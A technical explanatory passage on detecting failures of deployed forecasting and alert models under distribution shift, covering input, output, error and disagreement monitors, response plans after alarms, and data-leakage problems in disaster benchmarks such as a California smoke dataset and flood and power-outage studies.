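Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

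## Detecting the failure while the system is running

Since people are less likely to notice a missing warning than a surge of alerts like the one in Michigan, the company or hospital that operates a system can't rely on complaints alone. It can also monitor the system automatically, in four ways:

| What the operator monitors | What this needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
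| Inputs | A record of the training data | Values or combinations unlike the training data | Familiar inputs that now mean something else |
| Outputs | A record of past outputs | A sudden surge or drop in warnings | Wrong advice at the usual rate |
| Errors | Outcome labels, the later record of what happened | Any loss of accuracy that the labels reflect | Everything that happens before the labels arrive |
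| Disagreement | A live measurement or another forecast | Advice that conflicts with current conditions | Errors that both sources share |

### Inputs unlike the training data

The simplest check stores the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and flags anything outside that range. If a smoke model was trained on readings up to 150 and a monitor reports 300, the check raises an alarm before anyone can know whether the forecast is wrong.

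A range check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. One remedy is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of current inputs, μ is the list of their training averages, and Σ records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. Suppose two neighbouring air monitors usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both readings are two standard deviations above average, the distance is about 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, it is about 8.9, although neither reading is extreme. The cause could be a broken sensor or a narrow plume of smoke, and the distance doesn't show which.

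Developers of neural networks often measure this distance between the network's internal features instead of its raw inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that this is unreliable because a network learns only the features that help with its original task. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to pick out pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs.

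Checking the network's confidence has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. Their experiments used images, but their argument is a reason for operators to also check raw readings, such as the pollution level.

### Measuring a shift in the inputs

A single strange reading may be a fault, so many monitors compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data. One common measure, listed in the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

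D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_new(x)|.

Here F(x) is the share of values at or below x, so D is the largest gap between the two shares. It runs from 0, when the two sets of values have the same distribution, to 1, when they don't overlap. Here is an invented example with 1,000 daily PM2.5 readings from training and 20 recent ones:

| PM2.5 at or below | Training | Recent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
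| 10 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 35 | 95% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If no level between these has a wider gap, D is 0.45. For n training readings and m recent ones, chance alone would push D above roughly

1.36 × √((n + m) / (nm))

only 5% of the time. With 1,000 and 20 readings, this limit is 0.31, so the monitor would raise an alarm. The formula assumes that the readings are independent, and smoky days tend to come in runs, so the true rate of false alarms would be higher than 5%.

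This statistic works better for a smoky season than for the first day of a disaster. If 19 of the 20 readings are ordinary and today's is 300, today's reading can change D by only about 0.05. The statistic also ignores how extreme the highest values are. In the table, D would still be 0.45 if the five readings above 100 had been above 1,000. An operator worried about conditions more severe than any seen before therefore needs the range check as well.

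Tests on more complicated data need larger batches. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, simulated changes in the mix of patients having chest X-rays. With 4,000 images, their test detected a 40% increase in the proportion of men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A large hospital group might take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one might need months.

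An alarm about inputs can go off even when the system's advice hasn't got worse. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that measures of input drift correlate only weakly with loss of performance. Kore's team saw an example when COVID-19 reached three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the start and end of the first wave, after a delay, while the model's AUC stayed roughly the same.

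Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that tracking performance alone is a poor way to detect drift. But an operator usually cares about drift because it may do harm, and a stable AUC could mean there was little harm to detect. It could also mean that the AUC didn't measure the harm. The model looked for 14 kinds of abnormality, and its AUC for those doesn't measure how well it handled a disease that wasn't on the list.

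### An alarm on the number of sepsis alerts

Monitoring outputs requires only a count of what the system has told people. The weekly figures from Wong and colleagues for 24 hospitals show how such an alarm might have worked in 2020. A common rule sets the limit at

limit = mean + 3 × standard deviation,

using a period when the system was working normally. The nine weeks up to and including the week of the first COVID-19 case give these limits:

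| | Share of patients with an alert | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over nine weeks | 9.07% | 920.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.42 points | 39.5 |
| Limit | 10.32% | 1,039 |
| First week afterwards | 10.60% | 911 |
| Second week afterwards | 15.19% | 1,042 |

The share of patients crosses its limit in the first week, and the number of alerts barely crosses its own a week later. Since each figure is complete only when its week ends, the alarms would have come about two and three weeks after the first case, respectively. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so an alarm on the share might have given it a week or two more to respond.

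That estimate benefits from hindsight, because anyone choosing the rule today knows that the alerts rose. It also uses figures that no hospital had at the time, pooled across the group and lined up by each hospital's first case. A single hospital's figures vary more by chance. An average hospital in the group had about 423 patients, and even if every patient's alerts on every day were independent, its weekly share would have a standard deviation of about 0.53 points. The limit would then be at least 10.65%, and a first-week share of 10.60% would not have crossed it.

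The share rose in the first week because the number of patients dropped to 8,593, far below its lower limit of about 9,670. The alarm would therefore have been evidence that the hospitals' patients had changed, but not that the alerts were wrong. The right response would have been to review a sample of alerts.

The alarm would also go off by mistake more often than people might expect from a limit of three standard deviations. If the weekly figures follow a bell curve and the operator knows its true mean and spread, a figure will cross the upper limit by chance about once in 740 weeks. If the operator has to estimate both from nine weeks of data, this happens about once in 90 weeks. A hospital group with 50 such alarms would then get a false one roughly every two weeks, and a busy flu season could add more.

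Gradual changes call for a different rule. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several studies that use CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5).

Here zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which this week's figure exceeds the mean, and the operator raises an alarm when S passes a limit such as 4. If the share of patients with alerts settled at 9.5%, one standard deviation above the mean, it would stay below the ordinary limit, but S would grow by 0.5 a week and pass 4 in the ninth week. In the real series, this rule would have triggered an alarm for the share a week later than the simpler one, so it is useful alongside the simpler rule but would be a poor substitute for it in a sudden disaster.

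*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate output monitor on a model that predicted deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compared the model's predictions over the latest 14 days with earlier ones. It found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, whereas a comparison of the whole pandemic period with the years before found no significant shift. A long comparison period can therefore hide a short emergency, but a short one contains fewer patients, so its results vary more by chance.

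### Why a changed relation can pass the checks

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a fever in both February and April. In February, 40 of the 100 have a bacterial infection, but in April only 10 do, because most of the others have a new virus. If nothing else in the patients' records has changed, every check on the inputs gives the same result in both months, and so does every check on the model's scores, because the model calculates them from the same inputs.

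*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic a monitor computes from them, whatever happens to the outcomes. Better software can't remove this limit, because the inputs contain no information about a change that affects only the outcomes.

The limit also applies to a model's estimates of its own uncertainty. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) studies models that rank company shares. It proves that when only the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, no monitor that combines the model's predicted errors can detect the change better than chance. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), fraudsters exploit this by changing their methods while keeping their transactions statistically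 similar to legitimate ones.

Disasters are rarely such pure cases. In spring 2020 the mix of patients changed as well, and monitors could have detected that change if they compared the right variables. For example, traffic on an evacuated street at 9 a.m. may move at a speed the navigation app has recorded on many nights at 3 a.m., so a check on speed alone would find nothing unusual, while a check on speed and time of day together might.

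### Errors that become known too late

Outcome labels can reveal that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, but the operator has to wait for the outcomes, collect enough cases and then decide what the errors mean. Subasri's model predicted death within two weeks. If its accuracy fell on 1 March, the operator would not have full outcomes for that day's patients until 15 March, or for the first week's patients until 21 March. Instacart's shoppers reported missing items as soon as they reached the shelf, but an earthquake alert can be scored only after it has helped or harmed people.

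A disaster can also leave labels missing or wrong. An evacuated neighbourhood has few drivers left to report a closed road, and a power cut can shut down the air monitor that would have shown the forecast was wrong. Kore and colleagues warn that automatic labelling software may be affected by the same drift as the model, so its labels can be wrong just when the operator needs them.

One compromise is to let software label every case and have people check a few. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops a monitor of this kind. The basic estimate is

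error rate = rate by software labels on all cases + (true rate − rate by software labels) on the checked cases.

Suppose software reads the notes for 1,000 sepsis alerts and judges 60% of the alerts wrong. Doctors review a random 50 of the alerts and find 80% wrong, where the software had judged 62% wrong. The corrected estimate is 60% + (80% − 62%) = 78%. The doctors review only 50 charts instead of 1,000, but with so few cases the estimate could still be off by several percentage points.

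Even with labels, a rise in errors doesn't show what has gone wrong. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, points out that standard error monitors treat every alarm as a sign that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, although errors can also rise because harder cases have become more common. Retraining is the right repair when the relation has changed. When only the mix of cases has changed, retraining can make the model's probabilities less accurate, and the right repair is to reweight the old data or collect more.

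Oda's monitor, which aims to identify the type of change, made no mistakes in 40 runs on artificial data. He notes that this result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. The monitor also has a delay, because it needs a window of data before it can classify a change.

Retraining after an alarm seems to have helped in Toronto, though it is hard to tell how much. Subasri and colleagues report that during the pandemic, a model updated when the monitor detected a shift had an AUC 0.44 higher than one left unchanged. That difference seems too large. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance, yet in the main evaluation the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups the paper lists. The best schedule updated the model every 120 days, using 60 days of data to allow for late labels. That would have been too slow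 for the first weeks of the pandemic.

### Disagreement with other evidence

An operator who can't wait for outcomes can check the advice against current data, such as the latest air monitor reading for smoke. On the smoky days in 2023 when the morning reading was already above 35 but Aurora gave no warning, an app could have detected the conflict at once and shown users the reading instead of the forecast.

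This would still have left most smoky days without a warning, because Aurora and the morning reading together flagged at most 94 of the 219. On the other 125 or more days, the smoke arrived later and neither source indicated it. Comparison with the persistence baseline has the same limitation.

A physics-based forecast can warn of an event before it arrives, and it may fail on different events from an AI model. But agreement between forecasts is only weak evidence that they are right. In the smoke study, all six forecasts missed the San Francisco episode. When forecasts disagree, the operator also has to know which one to believe. GEOS-CF's forecasts would have disagreed with Aurora's on many smoky days, but most of GEOS-CF's warnings were false.

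Some monitors instead compare several versions of the same model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a monitor called D3M, which generates many slightly different versions by varying the network's last layer. For each version k, it calculates

disagreement rate(k) = cases where version k and the main model differ / all cases.

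D3M takes the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model and compares it with the rates from ordinary data. If that version disagrees on 9 of 50 patients, the rate is 18%. If only one ordinary batch in ten reaches 15%, the monitor raises an alarm because 18% is above that level.

When the model was given tissue images from a hospital outside its training data, D3M detected the fall in accuracy 89% of the time from 10 images and 99% from 50. On heart-disease records from different hospitals, it detected the fall 38% of the time from 10 patients and 69% from 50, and the rate differed greatly between training runs. D3M's main advantage is that it is designed to ignore harmless changes. It gave few false alarms in a test on hospital patients from 2018 onwards, for whom the model still predicted deaths about as well as before.

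Versions of one model can agree on the same mistake, as the forecasts for Hurricane Lee did when the training data lacked strong storms. D3M calculates disagreement from the inputs alone, so it can't detect a change in what the inputs mean if the inputs themselves stay the same. Unlike another version of the same model, an air monitor or a pressure reading from a storm supplies new information.

### A limit on unwanted recommendations

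Monitoring detects a problem after it has started, whereas conformal risk control sets a threshold in advance to keep the average rate of some error below a chosen level. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) use conformal risk control to limit unwanted videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese platform where users can report a video or ask not to see more like it.

The recommender gives each video a score and shows only those that score at least λ. To choose λ, the operator takes n users whose reactions are already known, called the calibration cases. For each possible λ, R(λ) is the average share of unwanted videos that these users would have seen. The standard method picks the lowest λ that satisfies

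(n × R(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable share. The added 1 allows for the worst case, a new user who wants none of the videos.

Suppose there are 99 calibration users and α is 5%. At a threshold of 0.6, 5% of the videos are unwanted, and the formula gives (99 × 0.05 + 1) / 100 = 5.95%, which is above α. At 0.7, 3.8% are unwanted and the formula gives 4.76%, so the operator can use 0.7.

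A higher threshold leaves fewer videos to recommend. De Toni's team fills the gaps with videos the user has already watched and not reported. These are safer but not certain to be safe, since about 8% of users in the data reported a video they had previously watched without reporting it.

The guarantee assumes that the new cases and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This is reasonable when both come from the same ordinary weeks. After a flood, videos that were harmless the week before may be unwanted or dangerous, and the true share at a threshold of 0.7 might be 30%. The formula would still give 4.76%, because it uses only the old reactions.

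Recalibrating would require new reactions from users, which are scarce. De Toni and colleagues kept only users who had given negative feedback at least once, and even among them, 60% reported no more than one video in 1,000. The typical user watched 4,623 videos in a month and, at that rate, would report fewer than five of them.

The guarantee also covers only an average, so a single day can exceed the limit. If 4% of recommendations are unwanted on 364 days and all recommendations are unwanted on the day of a disaster, the average for the year is 4.3%, still under the 5% limit. An operator could apply the same method to missed warnings about smoke or floods, but the calibration cases would have to include enough dangerous days to measure how often the system misses a warning.

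### What to do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if someone knows how to respond. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarises three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring and they still had to work out how much deviation should trigger action. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The report focuses on generative AI, but monitoring a forecast or a sepsis score raises the same problems.

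The plan has to allow for false alarms, because serious failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in one week out of 500, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal weeks. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.002 × 0.9) / (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.01) = 15%,

or about one in seven. Switching the system off then makes sense if

p × H > (1 − p) × B,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm from leaving a failed system on, and B is the benefit lost by switching off a good one. When p is 15%, H has to be more than about five and a half times B. An evacuation app that tells people to stay in a flood zone could easily meet this condition, while a shop that recommends the wrong light bulbs probably wouldn't.

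An operator can respond to an alarm without switching the system off. A smoke app could keep its forecast on screen but put the latest measurement and the official alert above it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a hospital could log the alarms for a committee to review, or respond with a closer audit or retraining. Periodic review may suit slow drift, but a committee that meets once a month is too slow for the first week of an epidemic.

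Whoever or whatever has the authority to switch the system off therefore has to be able to act as fast as the hazard develops. Wong and colleagues say that health systems that use AI alerts have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them quickly. A hospital could let the nurse in charge mute a ward's alerts overnight and leave any longer pause to the committee. An earthquake system has only seconds to respond, so its engineers have to program the fallback in advance.

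*Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which human oversight was correct only about half the time, mainly because overseers put their organisation's goals first. That research concerned discrimination, so the figure may not apply to emergencies, but the same conflict of interest arises there. For example, a manager who withdraws a shop's recommendations during a storm may have to explain the lost sales. Kennedy's team adds that developers of educational software rarely provide real-time monitoring, so teachers usually learn what the system recommended only afterwards, from summaries and dashboards.

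Rules agreed in advance make such decisions easier. An operator could set the app to withhold its forecast automatically when the measured PM2.5 is above 150 and the forecast is below 35, and allow only a named forecaster to restore it. Staff on duty would not need the courage to withhold the forecast themselves, and if the app withheld it by mistake, users would go without a forecast for a few hours.

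What users see while a system is off matters as much as the decision to switch it off. If an air-quality app stops sending warnings, people may assume the air is safe. It would be better for the app to show that the forecast is unavailable, along with the latest reading, its time, and the official advice. Hospital staff who have relied on sepsis alerts also need to know that the alerts are off, so that they go back to checking patients themselves.

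The operator also needs a rule for switching the system back on. The alarm can stop before the model is reliable again, because a monitor that compares recent weeks with each other will eventually treat disaster conditions as normal. The operator can keep the model running with its outputs hidden from users, compare those outputs with what happens, and restore the system once the model is accurate under the new conditions.

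## Checking before release which disasters the data cover

Monitoring can detect a failure only after conditions have changed. Before release, developers can count the past disasters in the training data and test the model on disasters they withheld from training. Both checks can reveal conditions for which they have no evidence, but neither predicts how the model will do in a disaster worse than any on record.

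### Counting disasters instead of hours

*Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events*, which presents the California smoke benchmark of July 2026, breaks down its data by severity. The benchmark has 650,091 hourly PM2.5 readings, taken at 79 monitoring stations between February 2013 and November 2025. Of these, 93.8% are below 35.5 micrograms per cubic metre and only 0.28% are above 225.5, where the US air quality index reaches "hazardous". The median is 9 and the highest reading is 1,249.

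The 0.28% still amounts to 1,832 hours, which may sound like plenty of examples. But hours from the same episode of smoke resemble each other, so they teach a model much less than the same number of hours from separate episodes. A standard formula estimates how many independent readings a set of related ones is worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of readings, m is the number from each episode, and ρ is the correlation between readings from the same episode. Suppose 1,800 hazardous readings came from ten episodes, 180 from each, and ρ is 0.5. They are then worth 1,800 / 90.5, or about 20 independent readings. The benchmark's counts don't show how many episodes its hazardous hours came from.

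Developers should therefore count events rather than stations or patients. Several fires can feed a single episode of smoke that reaches dozens of stations, and that episode is one event. The 24 hospitals in the study of sepsis alerts treated thousands of patients in spring 2020, but their data cover one epidemic and so provide only one example of how the model copes with a new disease.

### Why ordinary test data leak

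Developers usually hold back some of their data to test the model. If they choose the test examples at random, some may be almost identical to training examples. In the California benchmark, each example is 72 hours long. The model receives the first 48 hours and forecasts the next 6, 12 or 24. A new example starts every six hours, so neighbouring examples share 66 of their 72 hours, and a random split would often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) uses the term "similarity leakage" for training and test sets that share some or all of their data.

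Splitting by date avoids most of these near copies, but a fire that is burning on the cut-off date appears in both the training and test data. The model trains on the fire's first weeks and is tested on its later ones, with the same source of smoke, similar weather and the same station. The benchmark's sequences average about 80 days, so this can affect a lot of data. A date split would still be a fair test of a system that retrains during a long fire, but it is too easy a test of how the system will do when a new fire starts.

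Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, measured how much the choice of test data matters. They trained models to predict power cuts from the weather in each county on the US East Coast, using 28 dates between 2018 and 2023 when at least 40 counties had unusually large outages. These are the average errors for the version that used only weather data:

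| Withheld for testing | Error in share of customers without power | Error in number of customers without power |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the data | 6.0 points | 1,807 |
| One whole state at a time | 6.1 points | 2,186 |
| One whole date at a time | 7.8 points | 2,766 |

With a random split, the model can learn from one county how badly a storm hit the county next door. When Essus's team instead withheld every county's data from the same date, the error rose by 30% for the share of customers without power and by 53% for the number. An electricity company deciding where to send repair crews before a storm is in the same position as the model in this second test, because it has no outage data from that storm yet.

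Essus and colleagues also report that, on withheld dates, the models predicted the number of customers no better than a baseline that gives every county the same average. When predicting the share of customers, the models consistently beat the baseline only for hurricanes. The baseline had an unfair advantage, because it uses the average of the test data, which nobody knows before the storm. But the test may also have favored the models, because the team withheld dates rather than whole storms. If two of the 28 dates belonged to one storm, a model could have trained on one and been tested on the other.

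### How the California benchmark withholds fires

The benchmark keeps each fire's data together in five steps:

1. Pair each of 1,375 fires with the nearest station, up to 100 km away, and take that station's hourly readings for the period of the fire.
2. Drop every sequence with fewer than 72 consecutive hours, which leaves 891.
3. Sort the 891 sequences into five bands by their highest reading, then deal out each band at random among five groups, so that every group gets a similar mix of mild and severe smoke.
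4. Cut the sequences into 72-hour examples, 277,866 in all. Each example stays in its sequence's group.
5. Train a model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Repeat this until every group has served as the test, and average the results.

The benchmark's name for this is leave-one-incident-out, although each round actually withholds between 176 and 180 sequences.

### Scores that disagree about the same model

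The benchmark reports three kinds of score. One is the mean error, which is the average size of the errors, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Another is the root mean square error (RMSE), which squares the errors before averaging and so gives much more weight to large ones. If 99 forecasts are wrong by 3 micrograms and one is wrong by 230, the mean error is about 5.3 but the RMSE is about 23.2.

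The third score, F1, measures warnings. An example counts as hazardous if PM2.5 goes above 225.5 in any hour of the forecast period, and the forecast counts as a warning if it does the same. F1 then combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both are high. These are some of the results, averaged over the three forecast periods:

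| Model | Mean error | RMSE | F1 above 35.5 | F1 above 225.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 6.44 | 16.23 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| BiLSTM, trained on the fires | 5.16 | 12.58 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| TimesFM, pretrained | 5.56 | 14.37 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained | 5.61 | 23.45 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned on the fires | 5.43 | 15.67 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The BiLSTM is a small recurrent network that reads the 48 hours forwards and backwards. TimesFM and Chronos-2 are foundation models trained on large collections of other time series so that they could forecast new ones without further training. The BiLSTM had the best score in every column. At the hazardous level, its F1 was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for Chronos-2, the best pretrained model.

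At the hazardous level, TimesFM and another pretrained model, Time-MoE, did slightly worse than persistence, which repeats the latest reading. Someone who compared only mean errors would still have chosen TimesFM over persistence, because its forecasts were closer to the measurements on average.

Chronos-2 had an ordinary mean error but by far the largest RMSE, which means a few of its forecasts were very wrong. Fine-tuning on the training fires mostly fixed this, cutting the RMSE from 23.45 to 15.67. But its F1 score fell from 0.54 to 0.51 at the hazardous level, and also fell at the three lower levels reported. A developer who looked only at the errors would have thought the model had become safer. The drops in F1 are small and the scores have no error bars, so the drops could be due to chance.

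F1 also doesn't show whether a model mostly misses warnings or gives false ones. A model with 85% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.63, and so does a model with 50% precision and 85% recall. For a person with asthma, the second model is much better. The paper argues that a missed warning about smoke does far more harm than a false one, so it would have been useful to report recall separately.

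### Severe smoke in every training set

The benchmark spreads the fires in each severity band across all five groups, so every model, trained on four groups, learns from about four fifths of the worst fires. This is a sensible way to make the five tests comparable, but it means the BiLSTM's score of 0.63 measures how well it recognises hazardous smoke from new fires after training on plenty of such smoke. The score is hardly a test of how it would handle a severity absent from its training data.

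A second problem could have favoured the BiLSTM. Fires often burn at the same time near the same station, and one station in the benchmark serves 84 fires. The benchmark repeats a shared station's readings for each fire, so 650,091 measurements become 1,726,019 records. At least 62% of the records must therefore be measurements that appear under more than one fire.

Suppose fires A and B both burned near one station in the same August. The benchmark treats them as two sequences, although they contain the same hourly readings. If A is in a training group and B is in the test group, the model has already trained on the hours it is supposed to forecast. This would happen often, because two sequences with the same highest reading fall into the same severity band, and splitting each band among five groups puts them in different groups about four times in five.

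The groups keep together all examples from one fire at one station, but examples from the same station and time can still fall into different groups. This overlap could help the BiLSTM and the fine-tuned models, which trained on the other groups, but not the pretrained models that had no further training. Part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.54 may therefore come from leakage, though the size of that part is unclear because a small network may not memorise much. The overlap can't explain why TimesFM did worse than persistence, because neither trained on the fires. It also can't explain why Chronos-2's F1 fell after fine-tuning, because it should have raised the score.

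The benchmark's developers could easily fix this by putting all sequences that share any readings into the same group and running the test again. Keeping together all stations that the same smoke reached would be safer still, since two stations 20 km apart can record nearly the same episode.

### Withholding the worst floods

To test a model on events more severe than any it was trained on, developers have to withhold the most severe events from training. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, using 34 years of data from each of 531 US river basins. For each river, they estimated the five-year flood, a flow exceeded in one year out of five on average. They trained their models only on years that stayed below that flow and tested them on years that went above it.

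The models use a year of weather to predict each day's flow, so if they had trained on the year just after a test flood, their inputs would have included the weather that caused it. To prevent this, the team left 365-day gaps between training and test periods, which used up 28% of the data.

For the rarest floods, the errors were close to 60% of the measured flow. All the models predicted too little in the most extreme cases. Like the Swiss river model, the recurrent network had a ceiling on its predictions, which was 83.9 mm of water a day. In the Pacific Northwest, seven of the ten basins with the largest errors had floods above that ceiling.

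Even this mainly tests severity that was new to one river. The network trained on all 531 basins together, so a flow that was unprecedented in a dry basin may have been ordinary in a wet one. The California data would allow a stricter test, in which developers train only on fires whose smoke stayed below 125.5 everywhere and test on fires whose smoke rose above 225.5.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues emphasize that this kind of split is a stress test, and that the model people use should train on all the data. After the test, developers should therefore put the worst events back and retrain. The final model will probably do better than the test suggested, but developers will have no severe events left to check it with.

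### Disasters from other places

If the count of severe events is too low, the obvious remedy is to add events from elsewhere. This worked for hurricanes, where a weather model trained without strong storms from one ocean could learn from those in another.

When Essus and colleagues withheld a whole state from the training data for their power-cut models, the error in the predicted share of customers without power barely rose, from 6.0 to 6.1 points. But the training data still included neighbouring states on the same day, so a model tested on North Carolina may have learned from Virginia how much damage the storm did. To find out whether data from other states help in a new storm, the team would have to withhold the state and the date together. The average also hides poor results in Delaware and Massachusetts, where the models consistently did worse than the baseline.

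A model's accuracy in a new place also depends on what it predicts. The error in the number of customers rose by about a fifth in a state that was new to the model, because that number depends on how many people live there. The share of customers is easier to transfer from a rural county to a suburban one.

### Artificial and repeated disasters

Developers can also create artificial examples. One common method, SMOTE, takes two similar rare cases a and b and makes a new one between them:

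new case = a + u(b − a), where u is a random number from 0 to 1.

Essus and colleagues note that an earlier study of power outages used SMOTE because most of its records contained no outages. SMOTE adds synthetic rare cases by interpolating between real ones, so it can't create cases more severe than those already in the data. From storms with gusts of 90 and 110 km/h, it can create one with gusts of 100 km/h but not one with gusts of 150 km/h.

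A physics-based simulation can cover conditions missing from the historical record, but its errors become part of the training data. These errors can be very large for smoke. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* cites simulations of California's 2018 Camp Fire whose results spanned a range of nearly 1,000 micrograms, depending on the assumptions about emissions and how high the smoke rose. A model would learn very different things depending on which of these simulations it was trained on.

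There is little direct evidence that simulated disasters improve forecasts of real ones, and the StormGen study doesn't provide any. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the simulated disasters and one without, and scoring both on real disasters left out of both training sets.

Simulations can also serve as an input. In *Exploring the ability of LSTM-based hydrological models to simulate streamflow time series*, Martel, Arsenault and colleagues (2025) tried six ways to improve predictions of flood peaks on 88 rivers in Quebec. A simple recurrent network did about as well as HYDROTEL, a physics-based model. Networks that also received HYDROTEL's simulated flows did better than HYDROTEL alone.

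This result also needs a check for leakage. Martel's team tested the networks on rivers withheld from training, but had adjusted HYDROTEL to each river's measured flows from 1979 to 2017. If the networks received HYDROTEL's simulations in the test, they had indirect information about the withheld rivers.

The six methods also included using data from other rivers and oversampling rare examples, which means repeating them so that they count for more in training. Like other kinds of reweighting, oversampling can't help with a condition that has no examples. Repeating eight severe fires 20 times gives 160 sequences, but the model still learns from only eight fires and may memorise them. Developers also have to split the data into training and test sets before they make the copies. Otherwise, copies of one fire can end up in both sets, and the model will score best on the cases it has memorised.

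### Whether physical laws help

A third remedy is to build physical laws into the model. Acuña Espinoza's team compared the recurrent network with a hybrid in which a network sets the parameters of a simple physics model. The physics model tracks water in a set of storage buckets, so the hybrid's predictions have no fixed ceiling. The hybrid predicted higher peaks than the recurrent network and had slightly smaller errors in the most extreme cases. But for floods rarer than once in 25 years, the difference between the two models was smaller than the difference between training runs of the same model.

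Requiring the hybrid to conserve water can cause errors when the inputs are wrong. In two Oregon basins, the recorded rain during an extreme flood was less than the water that flowed out. The hybrid can't release more water than it has received, so its predictions had to be too low. The rain gauges may have missed some of the rain, or melting snow may have supplied the difference. An earlier study, *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), found that forcing a recurrent network to conserve water made its predictions of extreme events worse. With or without this constraint, the network was still more accurate than two conventional models when the training data contained no extreme floods.

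Physics has helped more clearly in pollution forecasting. In *Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution at the kilometre scale*, Kheder, Boy and Liu (2026) compared their AI model Foehn with a version without the calculation that traces air back along the forecast wind to its origin. The calculation reduced the error by about 6% for forecasts one day ahead and by half as much at three days, with no significant benefit after that. The version without it detected fewer extremes three days ahead in every region.

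The calculation gives Foehn information that it would otherwise have to infer. When Kheder's team added records of emissions from human activities, forecasts improved in Europe and the Americas but became about 4% worse across most of Africa, where desert dust and fires dominate and the records miss many local sources. Adding physical knowledge therefore seems to help when the information is accurate, but can do harm when it makes the model rely on bad data.

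### Removing clues that belong to one disaster

A model can also fail in a new disaster because it has learned details that were useful only in the old ones. *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in software that sorts Twitter posts for relief organisations into categories such as damaged infrastructure or missing people. If many posts with the hashtag #JakartaFlood reported damaged roads, the software may learn to associate the hashtag with damage, which doesn't help it sort posts about a flood in another city.

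Their method first finds the words that belong to a particular event, which are mainly names, hashtags and numbers. During training, it hides each of them half the time, so that the model has to rely on the rest of the post. It also trains a second, smaller model on those words alone. The two models' predictions are combined as

prediction = 0.9 × main model + 0.1 × small model.

The small model absorbs some of the contribution of event-specific words, and the developers discard it after training. The main model also learns to direct its attention separately for each type of disaster, so that the most common type doesn't dominate.

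The team tested the method on later disasters absent from the training data. On three collections of posts, F1 averaged over the categories rose from 68.6% to 70.7%, from 51.8% to 56.3% and from 50.4% to 54.1%. Hiding the words alone produced more than half of the gain on two of the three. The ordinary model did best on the disasters it had trained on but worse than the method on new ones, so a test on old disasters would have favoured the wrong model.

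These gains are modest, and the method must be given the type of disaster and trained on that type. It would therefore help more with another flood than with the first disaster of a new kind. Hiding numbers might also remove useful information about how severe an event is.

### Filters that delete real extremes

Removing a place name can help a model generalise, but removing the highest measurements makes it generalise less well. Developers routinely delete readings that look like faults, and correct readings can look like faults during a disaster.

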